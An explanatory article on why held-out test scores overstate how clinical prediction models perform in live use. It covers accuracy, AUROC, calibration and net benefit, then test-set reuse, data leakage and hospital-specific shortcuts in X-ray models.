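# Why test-set accuracy is a poor guide to how clinical AI models perform in live use

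## What does a test-set score measure?

A clinical prediction model takes information about a patient, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results or an X-ray, and returns an estimated risk. Diagnostic models estimate the chance that the patient has a disease now, and prognostic models estimate the chance of a later event, such as death in hospital. Some models are equations short enough to work out on paper, while others are deep neural networks, which learn patterns directly from raw data. One such network uses a normal-looking heart tracing to estimate whether the patient has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm.

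*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) cites more than 400 models for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and more than 600 for prognosis in COVID-19, and notes that very few models reach routine practice. A hospital considering one usually starts from a test-set score, such as 90% accuracy on records the developers had kept back. In live use, the same model often does worse than its score, sometimes does as well, and occasionally does better.

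### How developers get the score

Developers usually split their data into three parts. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, did this with records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Boston hospital, to predict which inpatients would die. Out of every 100 admissions in each year, they used 56 to train the model, 24 to choose settings such as the number and depth of its decision trees, and 20 to test the finished model. Machine-learning researchers call the second group the validation set. This can be confusing, because clinical statisticians use "validation" for any test of a finished model, as in "internal validation" and "external validation".

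Testing a model on held-out cases avoids grading it on the patients it learned from, but the score is still only an estimate of its performance in one setting. If X is the inputs and Y is the outcome (1 if the patient has the condition, 0 if not), their joint distribution P(X,Y) describes how often each combination of inputs and outcome occurs. If the test cases are a random draw from some distribution P_test(X,Y), the model's average score on them approaches its expected score under P_test as the number of cases grows. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, write performance as a function of both the model and the distribution. Performance can therefore change when the distribution changes, even if the model stays the same.

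A confidence interval for test-set accuracy reflects only the chance variation in which cases were drawn from P_test. A model that is right on 450 of 500 test cases has an accuracy of 90%, with a 95% interval of roughly 87% to 93%. Ten times as many cases would narrow that to about 89% to 91%, but neither interval indicates how accurate the model would be at another hospital. Random splitting can make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the training and test sets share the same hospital, years, machines and coding habits. Authors often describe the two sets as independent, which Collins and colleagues call a misnomer.

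### The measures, on ten patients

Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in ten ward patients. The hospital sets the alarm to sound when the predicted risk is 50% or more.

| Patient | Predicted risk | Alarm | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | yes | yes |
| B | 80% | yes | no |
| C | 70% | yes | yes |
| D | 60% | yes | no |
| E | 40% | no | no |
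| F | 30% | no | yes |
| G | 20% | no | no |
| H | 10% | no | no |
| I | 10% | no | no |
| J | 10% | no | no |

A and C are true positives (TP), and B and D are false positives (FP). F, who has sepsis but set off no alarm, is a false negative (FN), and the other five are true negatives (TN). In the formulas below, the log-odds of a risk p is ln(p / (1 − p)).

| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
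| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all patients | 7/10 = 0.70 |
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 5/7 = 0.71 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| AUROC | Share of sepsis/no-sepsis pairs in which the patient with sepsis has the higher predicted risk | 17/21 = 0.81 |
| Brier score | Mean of (predicted risk − outcome)² | 0.18 |
| Calibration intercept | a in: log-odds of sepsis = a + log-odds of predicted risk | −0.80 |
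| Calibration slope | b in: log-odds of sepsis = a + b × log-odds of predicted risk | 0.85 |

Sensitivity and PPV are easy to confuse. Sensitivity is the proportion of patients who turned out to have sepsis for whom the alarm sounded, while PPV is the proportion of alarms that were for patients with sepsis. A nurse responding to an alarm doesn't yet know whether the patient has sepsis. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, consider PPV more clinically relevant for this reason, though it varies with the prevalence of the condition.

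The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a chosen alarm threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against 1 − specificity at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the share of pairs, each made up of one patient with sepsis and one without, in which the model gives the patient with sepsis the higher risk. Suppose a model ranks ten patients from A (highest risk) to J (lowest), and A, C and F have sepsis. The three patients with sepsis and seven without make 21 pairs. A outranks all seven patients without sepsis, C outranks six and F outranks four, so the model ranks 17 of the 21 pairs correctly and its AUROC is 0.81. Chance would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, because the order would stay the same, even though no patient would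 then come near a treatment threshold.

Calibration, which the AUROC does not measure, is whether patients with a predicted risk of 30% have the event about 30% of the time. The ten predicted risks add up to 4.2 expected cases, but there were 3, so this model overestimates risk on average. The intercept measures this error as the constant that would have to be added to every patient's log-odds to make the totals agree; 0 is ideal and a negative value means overestimation. The slope measures whether the predictions are spread correctly. Its ideal value is 1, and a value below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. Ten patients are far too few to estimate the intercept or the slope reliably. The Brier score combines ranking and calibration in one figure, and lower is better. Predicting the ward average of 30% for all ten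 patients would score 0.21, so the model's 0.18 is a modest improvement on using no information about individual patients.

A model can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. ADNEX estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Van Calster and colleagues examined its results for 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer. The AUROC was 0.91 and the calibration slope 0.93, both good, but there were 23% more cancers than the model had predicted, and the calibration intercept was 0.81. The predicted risks were too low across almost the whole range, which the AUROC alone would not have shown.

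### Why plain accuracy misleads

Suppose that 3% of patients on a ward develop sepsis, or 30 in every 1,000. A model that never raises an alarm is right about the other 970, so it is 97% accurate but detects no cases. A model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity catches 24 of the 30 and raises 97 false alarms. It is right about 897 patients, so its accuracy is 89.7%, about seven points lower, although it is the more useful model. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians and researchers, warns of the same problem in screening for rare conditions. The Brier score has a related weakness. Predicting 3% for every patient scores 0.03, which looks much better than the 0.18 above but reflects only the rarity of the event.

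Accuracy is a poor guide even when cases are common, because it counts a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. Doctors often use a 10% risk threshold for ADNEX, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each cancer that gets the right one. At that threshold, the model flagged 414 women with cancer and 164 with benign tumours, and left unflagged 296 women with benign tumours and 20 with cancer, giving an accuracy of 79%. Van Calster and colleagues then recalibrated the model so that its predicted risks better matched these women's outcomes, but accuracy fell. Sensitivity had risen and specificity had fallen, a change most surgeons would accept if missing a cancer is considered nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary advanced operation.

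Net benefit takes that trade into account. For n patients and a threshold t, it equals TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t). At the 10% threshold, ADNEX scored 0.44, while giving every woman the advanced operation without using a model scores 0.43. The margin is slim because the model spared 296 women an unnecessary operation but missed 20 cancers. Each missed cancer counts as much as nine unnecessary operations, so those 20 cancel 180 of the 296. The model still did better at every threshold that the clinicians thought reasonable, but an AUROC of 0.91 doesn't show the size of its advantage.

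### What each kind of validation holds constant

All these measures can be computed on any set of patients with known outcomes, and the choice of patients matters at least as much as the choice of measure.

| Validation | Test cases | What stays as it was in development | What can differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Held-out cases from the same source | Hospital, period, equipment, definitions, way of extracting data | Only which patients chance put in the test set |
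| Temporal | Later cases from the same source | Hospital, and usually database and definitions | Patient mix, treatments, coding habits |
| External | Cases from another institution | Often, the use of cleaned-up past records | Patients, equipment, clinical practice, record-keeping |
| Silent run | Patients arriving now where the hospital means to use the model | Care without the model, since clinicians do not see its output | All of the above, and the live data feed |

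Wan, Caffo and Vedula (2022), in *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models*, distinguish reproducibility, which is performance in new patients from an identical population, from transportability, which is performance in a different but related population. Internal validation can only measure reproducibility. Developers with data from several places can partly test transportability by leaving out one place at a time. ISARIC 4C, a model of deterioration in COVID-19 patients, was built and tested this way with data from 74,944 people in nine UK regions, using eight regions to build the model and the ninth to test it. The AUROC stayed between 0.75 and 0.77 throughout, which is decent evidence that the model transfers between parts of the UK.

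Results do not always hold up so well. Epic, a large vendor of hospital record software, reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) found a pooled AUROC of 0.65 in outside evaluations. Even a good external result does not guarantee that a model will perform well at the next hospital. Collins and colleagues expect performance to vary with place and period, and conclude that nobody can prove a model is always valid. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point.

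A silent run comes closest to live use. The model runs on current patients in real time, but nobody treating them sees the result. *The silent trial* describes one for a model that detects obstructive hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney from blocked urine flow, in infants. The model's AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent run, which is no better than chance. The team found that the infants' ages, the balance between left and right kidneys, and the image format had all changed. After corrections, the model reached 0.85 to 0.91 on two silent datasets. More held-out images from the original collection would presumably have been in the old format, so testing on them would not have revealed the problem.

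But silent runs vary in quality. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported measures like those above, but far fewer described checking the model's output against the clinical truth on site.

### Names for what changes

Any difference between P(X,Y) in the test data and P(X,Y) in live use is a dataset shift. Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024), in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, give the two ways to factor the distribution:

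P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

P(X) is the mix of inputs, P(Y) the prevalence of the condition, P(Y|X) the risk for a patient with given inputs, and P(X|Y) the mix of inputs among patients with or without the condition. The common name for a shift in the data depends on which of these changes.

- In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. An urban hospital that takes over rural practices will see a different mix of patients, but a patient with given inputs still runs the same risk.
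- Label drift is a change in the outcome variable, either because P(Y) moves (prevalence shift, as with influenza in winter) or because the hospital counts different patients as cases (definition change). Sepsis rates in the studies that Patel and colleagues reviewed ran from 4.0% to 12.1%, and a bare rate does not reveal which of the two is at work.
- In concept drift, P(Y|X) itself changes, so that the same inputs imply a different risk. The arrival of COVID-19 was such a case, because it altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, as Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) observe in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*.

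These categories overlap. By Bayes' rule, P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) P(Y) / P(X), so a prevalence shift alone also changes the risk for given inputs, and Dolin and colleagues list changes in prevalence among the causes of concept drift. It is clearer to keep "concept drift" for changes that prevalence does not explain. Their definition of concept drift also requires P(X) to stay fixed, which will seldom happen in a real hospital because several shifts can occur at once.

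Covariate shift can also lower a model's performance, even though patients with the same features have the same risk as before. A model tends to fit best for the kinds of patients most common in its training data, and the live patients may be different. The shift can also raise the AUROC above the test score, for example on a ward where patients are easier to rank because each is either plainly well or plainly very ill. A hospital can monitor P(X) from the first day of use, but it can usually detect the other changes only once it has confirmed diagnoses.

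### Three ways a score can mislead

The performance gap is the score on retrospective test data minus the score in live use. It splits into two differences:

test score − live score = (test score − true performance in the source population) + (true performance in the source population − live score)

The score may have been too high even for the population the test set came from. In that case, the first difference is positive, and the model will perform worse than its score on the next patients at the hospital that supplied the data.

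The second difference is that the live population or the live data may not match the test set. A score measured correctly at one hospital may therefore be too high for a second hospital and too low for a third.

The score may also measure something other than what matters in care, and comparing test and live scores won't reveal this. A sepsis model could score exactly as well in live use as on the test set and still help nobody, if its alarm sounds after the doctor has ordered the antibiotics. *AI as an intervention* argues that developers should treat a clinical model as an intervention meant to improve patients' outcomes, and work backwards from that goal.

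## How can the score be too high even for the hospital it came from?

A test score can be too high even for the hospital that supplied the data, usually because the developers used the test cases to choose the model or because the model had information it won't have in live use.

### Overfitting and the best of 50 models

A model overfits when it learns chance details of its training cases along with the real patterns. A decision tree, for example, can keep dividing the training patients into smaller groups until each group holds one patient. It is then right about every training patient, but many of its rules hold for nobody else. The risk is greatest when a model has many inputs and few events to learn from. *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection* (2026), a review of 40 studies on tears in the wall of the body's main artery, found that 27.5% of the studies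 had too few events per input.

This kind of overfitting doesn't inflate the test score. If the tree correctly classifies 100% of the training cases and 75% of the held-out ones, 75% is a fair estimate of its accuracy. The test score can become too high when developers use the test set to choose between models.

Suppose a team builds 50 models, each with a long-run accuracy of 80% on the hospital's patients, and tests them all on the same 200 cases. The standard error of each score, which is the typical distance between the score and the long-run accuracy, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.028, or 2.8 points. Some models will score above 80% by luck and others below it. If their errors are independent, the best of the 50 will on average score about 2.25 standard errors above its long-run accuracy, or about 86%. That model's expected score on 200 new patients from the same hospital is still 80%.

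The same calculation for other numbers gives these expected scores for the winner:

| Test cases | Best of 10 models | Best of 50 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 84% | 86% | 89% |
| 500 | 83% | 84% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 81% | 81% | 81% |

The size of the test set matters more than the number of models tried. A team that tries 50 models on 200 cases inflates its score far more than one that tries 1,000 models on 10,000 cases.

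Models built for the same problem usually resemble each other, which reduces the inflation. If all 50 were copies of one model, they would get the same cases right, and choosing the best would not inflate the score. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 models built for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, whereas independent errors would have given 62%, so the correlation between their errors was about 0.6. If the 50 clinical models' errors were equally correlated, the winner's expected score would be about 84% instead of 86%.

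Disciplined developers can avoid the problem by choosing a model on the validation set and scoring it only once on the test set. *Machine learning for medical imaging* (Varoquaux and Cheplygina, 2022) describes "overfitting by observer", in which a researcher keeps adjusting a method after seeing its results, so that the test cases gradually become part of the development data.

### How much harm does reusing a test set do?

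Testing many models on the same cases could, in theory, make their scores badly wrong. Mania and colleagues explain that if a team fixes its k models before seeing any scores, the largest error on n test cases grows only as √(log k / n). If each new model depends on earlier scores, the error can grow as √(k/n) in the worst case, so four times as many models would double it.

Two large checks found that reusing a test set inflated scores much less than that. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller photograph collection, by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. Researchers had been tuning models on the old test sets for almost ten years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images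 were slightly harder and that reuse explained little of the fall. If tuning had caused it, the newest models should have lost the most, because they had the most opportunity to adapt to the old images. Instead they lost the least, and the ranking of the models barely changed. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older one fell from 93.0% to 84.9%.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, could separate the effect of reusing a test set from the effect of harder images. They studied 120 contests on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the most accurate model. Kaggle splits each test set in two, shows contestants their scores on the public part throughout, and decides the winner on a private part that they can't tune their models to. In the contests scored by accuracy, the average difference between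 public and private scores was mostly within two points and was negative as often as positive, even though the busiest contest drew 35,000 submissions. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, offer one explanation, which is that contestants who only check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best learn very little about the individual test cases.

These results carry over to medical test sets with many thousands of patients, but not to sets with a few hundred. Roelofs and colleagues found large gaps in five contests. One had a split that wasn't random, and the other four had tiny test sets, including one with about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. They suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to guard against such gaps, but medical researchers seldom have that many. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) examined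 papers from a leading medical imaging conference. The median classification test set had 500 images, and a quarter had fewer than 98. The typical lead over the next-best method was one point of accuracy, and they calculate that showing such a lead reliably would take at least eight times as many images. For 86% of the classification papers, they estimate a more than 5% chance that the claimed winner was no better than its rival.

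A medical contest shows how unreliable scores on a small test set can be. Elhalawani, Lin and colleagues ran the contest, described in *Machine Learning Applications in Head and Neck Radiation Oncology* (2018), in which teams had to predict whether a throat cancer was linked to human papillomavirus. The test set had 165 patients, split into a public and a private half. About 15% of the patients were virus-negative, so each half had only a dozen or so virus-negative patients. The team that led on the public half, with a perfect AUROC of 1.0, came last on the private half, with 0.52. The eventual winner did well on both.

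In a lung-cancer contest, one participant used the five-digit scores on the leaderboard to work out the true diagnosis of all 198 patients in the public test set and shared the method, according to *Reproducible Machine Learning Methods for Lung Cancer Detection Using Computed Tomography Images* (2020). Scores on small test sets can also be too low. Two of the contest's final top ten models had done worse than random guessing on those 198 patients.

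Varoquaux and Cheplygina examined eight medical imaging contests. In five, the random difference between public and private scores was larger than the winner's lead over the model at the top-10% mark. In a sixth, on outlining collapsed lungs in X-rays, scores fell by more than that lead from the public set to the private set. So overfitting to the test set does happen in medicine, but noise was the more common problem in these contests.

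### When test patients leak into training

Leakage can add far more to a score than choosing among models does. The simplest form is putting data from one patient in both the training and the test set. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (Datta and Miranda Soberanis, 2026) measured the effect on models for Parkinson's disease. One of its datasets has 195 voice recordings from 32 people, 24 of whom have the disease. If a developer splits the recordings at random, most people's voices end up in both sets, and a model can do well by recognising the speaker. The AUROC was 0.892 with a random split and 0.780 when all of a person's recordings stayed in the same set. The two set-ups also differed in how they weighted patients and healthy people, so leakage may not explain the whole drop.

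Their second comparison is cleaner because only the split differed. The model predicted disease severity from recordings made at home, about 140 per person. With a random split, it explained about 10% of the variation. When all of a person's recordings were kept on the same side of the split, it did slightly worse than predicting the average severity for everyone.

A model can identify a patient from their written record as easily as from their voice. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies for Multimodal Chest X-Ray* (2026) audited a dataset of 29,083 chest X-rays, each accompanied by values from the patient's record, such as laboratory results. The dataset has only 9,821 distinct sets of values, and nearly every set belongs to a single patient. All X-rays of the same patient have the same diagnoses, even when taken years apart. A model that has memorised the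 diagnoses for a set of values in the training data can therefore repeat them when those values appear in the test data, without using the X-ray.

Duplicates in public image collections create the same problem, as COVID-19 models showed. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) searched for every paper and preprint from 1 January to 3 October 2020 that described a new model to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course from chest X-rays or CT scans. They found 2,212 studies, kept 415 after initial screening and reviewed the 62 that passed a quality check. They judged none of the models to be of potential clinical use.

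Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, who reviewed 61 studies in a 2020 preprint, explain that the duplicates arose because anyone could upload images to many of the public collections, and people merged collections and reissued them under new names. They call the results "Frankenstein datasets". One team reported external validation on a collection that, unknown to them, contained both of their training datasets. The reviewers also warn that a whole field can overfit to one public dataset even if every team is careful. If 50 teams each test one model on it and only the best attracts attention, the effect is the same as if one team had tested 50 models and reported only the best.

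These studies had other faults besides leakage. Sixteen of the 61 compared adults who had COVID-19 with children aged one to five who had other pneumonias, so a model could score well through the shortcut of telling adults from children. The review rated the studies' methods but did not measure how much each fault raised the scores.

Duplicates still turn up in newer work. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) found scores 3 to 8 points higher on pathology slides that overlapped with a model's training data than on slides that did not. The group without overlap was small, and the size of the gap is uncertain.

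### Preparing the data before splitting it

Developers often have to reduce thousands of possible inputs to a manageable number. If they use the diagnoses to decide which inputs to keep, and do this before splitting the data, the test patients' diagnoses influence the choice.

Datta and Miranda Soberanis show how large the effect can be using blood samples from 59 people, 40 with Parkinson's and 19 without. Each sample has 22,277 measurements of gene activity. Even if none were related to the disease, about 1,100 would differ between the two groups by chance at the usual 5% significance level. Choosing the measurements that differ most between the groups across all 59 people picks up chance differences that are also present in the test patients, so the model appears to predict their diagnoses. The AUROC was 0.998 with this procedure and 0.711 when the measurements were chosen using only the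 training patients.

Choosing measurements by how much they varied, without looking at the diagnoses, made no difference to the score. There is some disagreement about whether this second procedure counts as leakage. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for researchers, treats it as leakage whenever test cases influence the model in a way that would be impossible in real use, even if no diagnosis is involved. This rule is sensible because it is simple and takes little effort to follow. But under it, counts of leaky studies can mix serious errors with nearly harmless ones. The aortic-dissection review, for instance, found that over 60% of its studies had selected inputs or filled in missing values before splitting the data, and these two steps may have very different effects.

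Another risky step is oversampling, in which developers copy cases of a rare condition, or generate similar ones, so that the model sees more of them. If they do this before splitting the data, copies or near-copies of one patient's record can end up in both the training and test sets.

### Information from the future

Leakage can occur even with a flawless split if the inputs include something that staff record after the model is supposed to make its prediction. Hospitals in the United States give each admission a set of diagnosis codes, mainly for billing, and finalise them after the patient has left. A patient may arrive with unexplained stomach pain, go into septic shock and die several days later. In a research database, the septic shock code is attached to the whole admission, but a live model on the first day would have a record only of the stomach pain.

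Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, used 422,534 admissions to Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, to test how well models could predict death in hospital from these diagnostic codes alone. They tested the models on later admissions, excluding anyone who was also in the training data. The best model had an AUROC of 0.976, and its strongest predictors included the codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. They then reviewed 92 frequently cited models that predicted outcomes within the same admission, using versions of the database these admissions came from. Of these models, 37 (40%) used the codes as inputs, even though the database's documentation warns against it.

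Other reviews have found the same fault. *Systematic review of risk prediction models for catheter-associated urinary tract infection* (2026) found that 10 of 12 models meant to work at admission used information from later in the stay. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (2026) describes many models that "predict" kidney disease from the laboratory values that doctors use to define it. Such a model may help sort records, but a high score is no evidence that it can detect the disease early.

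Treatments and test orders are harder to judge because they may be available when the model runs. Suppose doctors order blood cultures for 90% of patients who turn out to have sepsis and 10% of those who don't. A model that only checks for the order has 90% sensitivity, 90% specificity and an AUROC of 0.90. This is leakage if the hospital wants a warning before anyone suspects sepsis, because no order exists yet. Using the order isn't leakage if the model runs after it is placed, but by then the doctor already suspects sepsis. The Epic sepsis model's inputs included antibiotic orders. Images can contain similar clues. Varoquaux and Cheplygina note that X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung sometimes include the chest drain that doctors inserted to treat it.

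### How common is leakage?

The broadest survey, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023), collected 22 papers from 17 fields, many of them medical, in which researchers had reported errors in their own field's use of machine learning. All 22 papers reported leakage, and the errors affected 294 studies in total. In one example, a model for predicting high blood pressure used the patient's blood-pressure drugs as an input.

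Kapoor and Narayanan call their total a lower bound because they did not search systematically and most of the reviews had examined only published papers, not the code behind them. The total also can't be turned into a rate, because they were looking for papers that reported errors. Rates vary widely between reviews. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2022 preprint lists one medical review with problems in 21 of 24 studies and another with problems in 27 of 71.

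Recent audits disagree just as much about how common leakage is. The figures of 40% for diagnosis codes and 10 in 12 for catheter infections suggest it is common, but *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* (2026) rated 85 of 91 brain-imaging studies (93%) as having a low risk of leakage. Part of the difference may be real, since brain scans don't come with billing codes. But those reviewers relied on what each study reported about its methods, and a team that doesn't know about a leak can't report it. Van de Mortel and van Wingen (2025) argue in *Data leakage in machine learning studies creep into meta-analytic estimates* that leakage also carried over into a meta-analysis that rated brain scans above ordinary clinical data for predicting whether depression treatment would work.

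Developers can test for some leaks. *Model validation in machine learning* recommends shuffling the diagnoses and repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of inputs. The score should then drop to chance, and if it doesn't, information is passing between the training and test data. This check would catch the error in the gene-activity example but miss the billing codes, because shuffling the outcomes also breaks their link with the codes. To catch leaks of that sort, someone has to find out when each input becomes available. Ramadan and colleagues advise using the time the record system stored each item, since the date attached to an event can be earlier than the time anyone could have seen it.

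## Why can a model that does well at one hospital fail at another?

Even without data leakage, a model's test score may hold only for the hospital that supplied the data. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) lists differences in patients, medical practice, device settings and disease prevalence among the reasons a model gets worse in a new place. A model can also fail because it has learned to recognise the hospital instead of the disease.

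### How a shortcut raises the test score

A model can learn a shortcut when some feature of the site correlates with the diagnosis. Suppose hospital A treats sicker patients than hospital B, and its X-rays carry a different style of lettering. Training pushes a model towards whatever separates sick patients from healthy ones, and the lettering may be easier to detect than a faint shadow on the lung. If the developers pool the images and split them at random, the test set has the same mix of hospitals and lettering as the training set, so a model that uses the lettering gets a higher test score than one that ignores it.

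Suppose each hospital contributes 1,000 patients to the test set, and 30% of patients at A and 2% at B have the disease. A model that can tell only which hospital a patient comes from gives everyone at A a risk of 30% and everyone at B a risk of 2%. Pairing each of the 320 patients who have the disease with each of the 1,680 who don't gives 537,600 pairs. The AUROC counts a pair with equal predicted risks as half a correct ranking.

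| Patient with the disease | Patient without it | Pairs | Model's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| At A | At B | 294,000 | Correct |
| At A | At A | 210,000 | Tie |
| At B | At B | 19,600 | Tie |
| At B | At A | 14,000 | Wrong |

Across both hospitals, the AUROC is (294,000 + 229,600/2) / 537,600 = 0.76. Within either hospital, all patients get the same risk, so every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5. Checking calibration doesn't reveal this, because 30% of the patients given a 30% risk do have the disease. A patient's hospital does help predict their risk, but a doctor at A already knows which hospital the patient is in and needs help telling which patients there are more likely to have the disease.

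A shortcut can also make the worse of two models look better. Suppose one model ranks every patient at A above every patient at B and learns enough about lungs to rank 75% of the pairs within each hospital correctly. Its pooled AUROC is (294,000 + 0.75 × 229,600) / 537,600 = 0.87. A second model ignores the hospital and ranks 80% of pairs correctly, both within and between hospitals. It would serve both hospitals better, but its pooled AUROC is only 0.80.

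### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found this pattern in real X-rays. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. They trained the same kind of neural network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both, keeping each patient's images on one side of the split at those two hospitals. These were the AUROCs:

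| Trained on | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both pooled | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test set but only 0.733 and 0.805 when tested on each hospital's patients separately, about the same as the networks trained at each hospital alone. Ranking the pooled patients by hospital, without using the images, scored 0.861.

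Pooling the data inflated the score but did not clearly make the model worse. In Indiana, the network trained on data from both hospitals had the highest AUROC of the three, although the estimate was uncertain, with only 39 pneumonia images and a 95% interval of 0.745 to 0.885. A hospital that relied on the inflated score of 0.931 would have expected too much of the model, even if it was the best one available.

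Zech and colleagues then varied each hospital's pneumonia rate. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had 5% pneumonia overall, but the split of cases between the hospitals differed.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC on pooled test set | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
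| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The five models' ranking in Indiana is the reverse of their ranking on the pooled test sets. The Indiana figures are uncertain by about 0.09 either way, so neighbouring rows could easily change places. But the gap between the pooled score and the Indiana score was statistically clear in all four unbalanced sets and absent in the balanced one. This is stronger evidence for a shortcut than the first comparison, where other differences between the hospitals could have lowered the scores. In the Mount Sinai data, for example, an X-ray was labelled positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the other hospitals used.

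A separate network trained to identify the source hospital was right for all but 14 of 30,450 test images from NIH and Mount Sinai. It used the metal token that technicians place in the picture to mark left or right, but cropping out the token would not have hidden the source. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

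### COVID-19 models and the letters on an X-ray

Many early COVID-19 models could use an even stronger shortcut. Their developers took all the positive X-rays from one source and all the negative ones from another, so anything that identified the source also gave the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, copied this design to find out what such models learn. They combined 408 positive images, mostly cropped from scientific publications, with 112,120 negative images from NIH. They also built a dataset they expected to be fairer, with 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images. Both sets of images came from the same region of Spain, but from different periods and only partly from the same hospitals.

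Models trained on either dataset had an AUROC of about 0.99 on held-out images from that dataset, but DeGrave and colleagues measured 0.76 and 0.70 on images from the other dataset. The models lost roughly half or more of their advantage over chance.

The team tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler models lost as much performance as complex ones. The Spanish positive cases were identified by laboratory tests, so some of those patients may have had normal-looking lungs. But the gap remained when the team counted only patients in whose X-rays a radiologist saw signs of COVID-19.

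The team also edited images. The letters that mark left and right on an X-ray differed in style between the sources. In one example, pasting the marker from a positive X-ray onto a negative one raised the predicted chance of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%. Almost none of 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size had as large an effect. The opposite swap lowered the prediction for the positive X-ray only from nearly 100% to about 99%, so the model must have been using other features too. One was the position of the patient's shoulders, which sat higher in the positive images.

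Shortcuts may have raised even the scores of 0.76 and 0.70. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, at new hospitals as well as familiar ones. If COVID-19 were more common among men at both, a model could use sex as a shortcut and still pass an external test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of disease account for only a minority of their models' performance. That may be right, but the experiments show only that such shortcuts are available at a new hospital and do not measure how much these models used them.

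### Shortcuts inside a single hospital

A hospital can't rule out shortcuts by training a model only on its own patients. At Mount Sinai, 41.1% of portable X-rays from the wards showed pneumonia, compared with 32.8% of those from the emergency department. A network correctly identified the department for all 6,254 test images. When Zech and colleagues looked at the images afterwards, they found that the departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's X-rays were stored with black and white reversed.

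This shortcut would not have helped a model much. Ranking those patients by department alone would give an AUROC of about 0.51, because the two rates are fairly close and few of the X-rays came from the emergency department. A scanner used only in intensive care, where disease is far more common than in an outpatient clinic, could distort a score much more.

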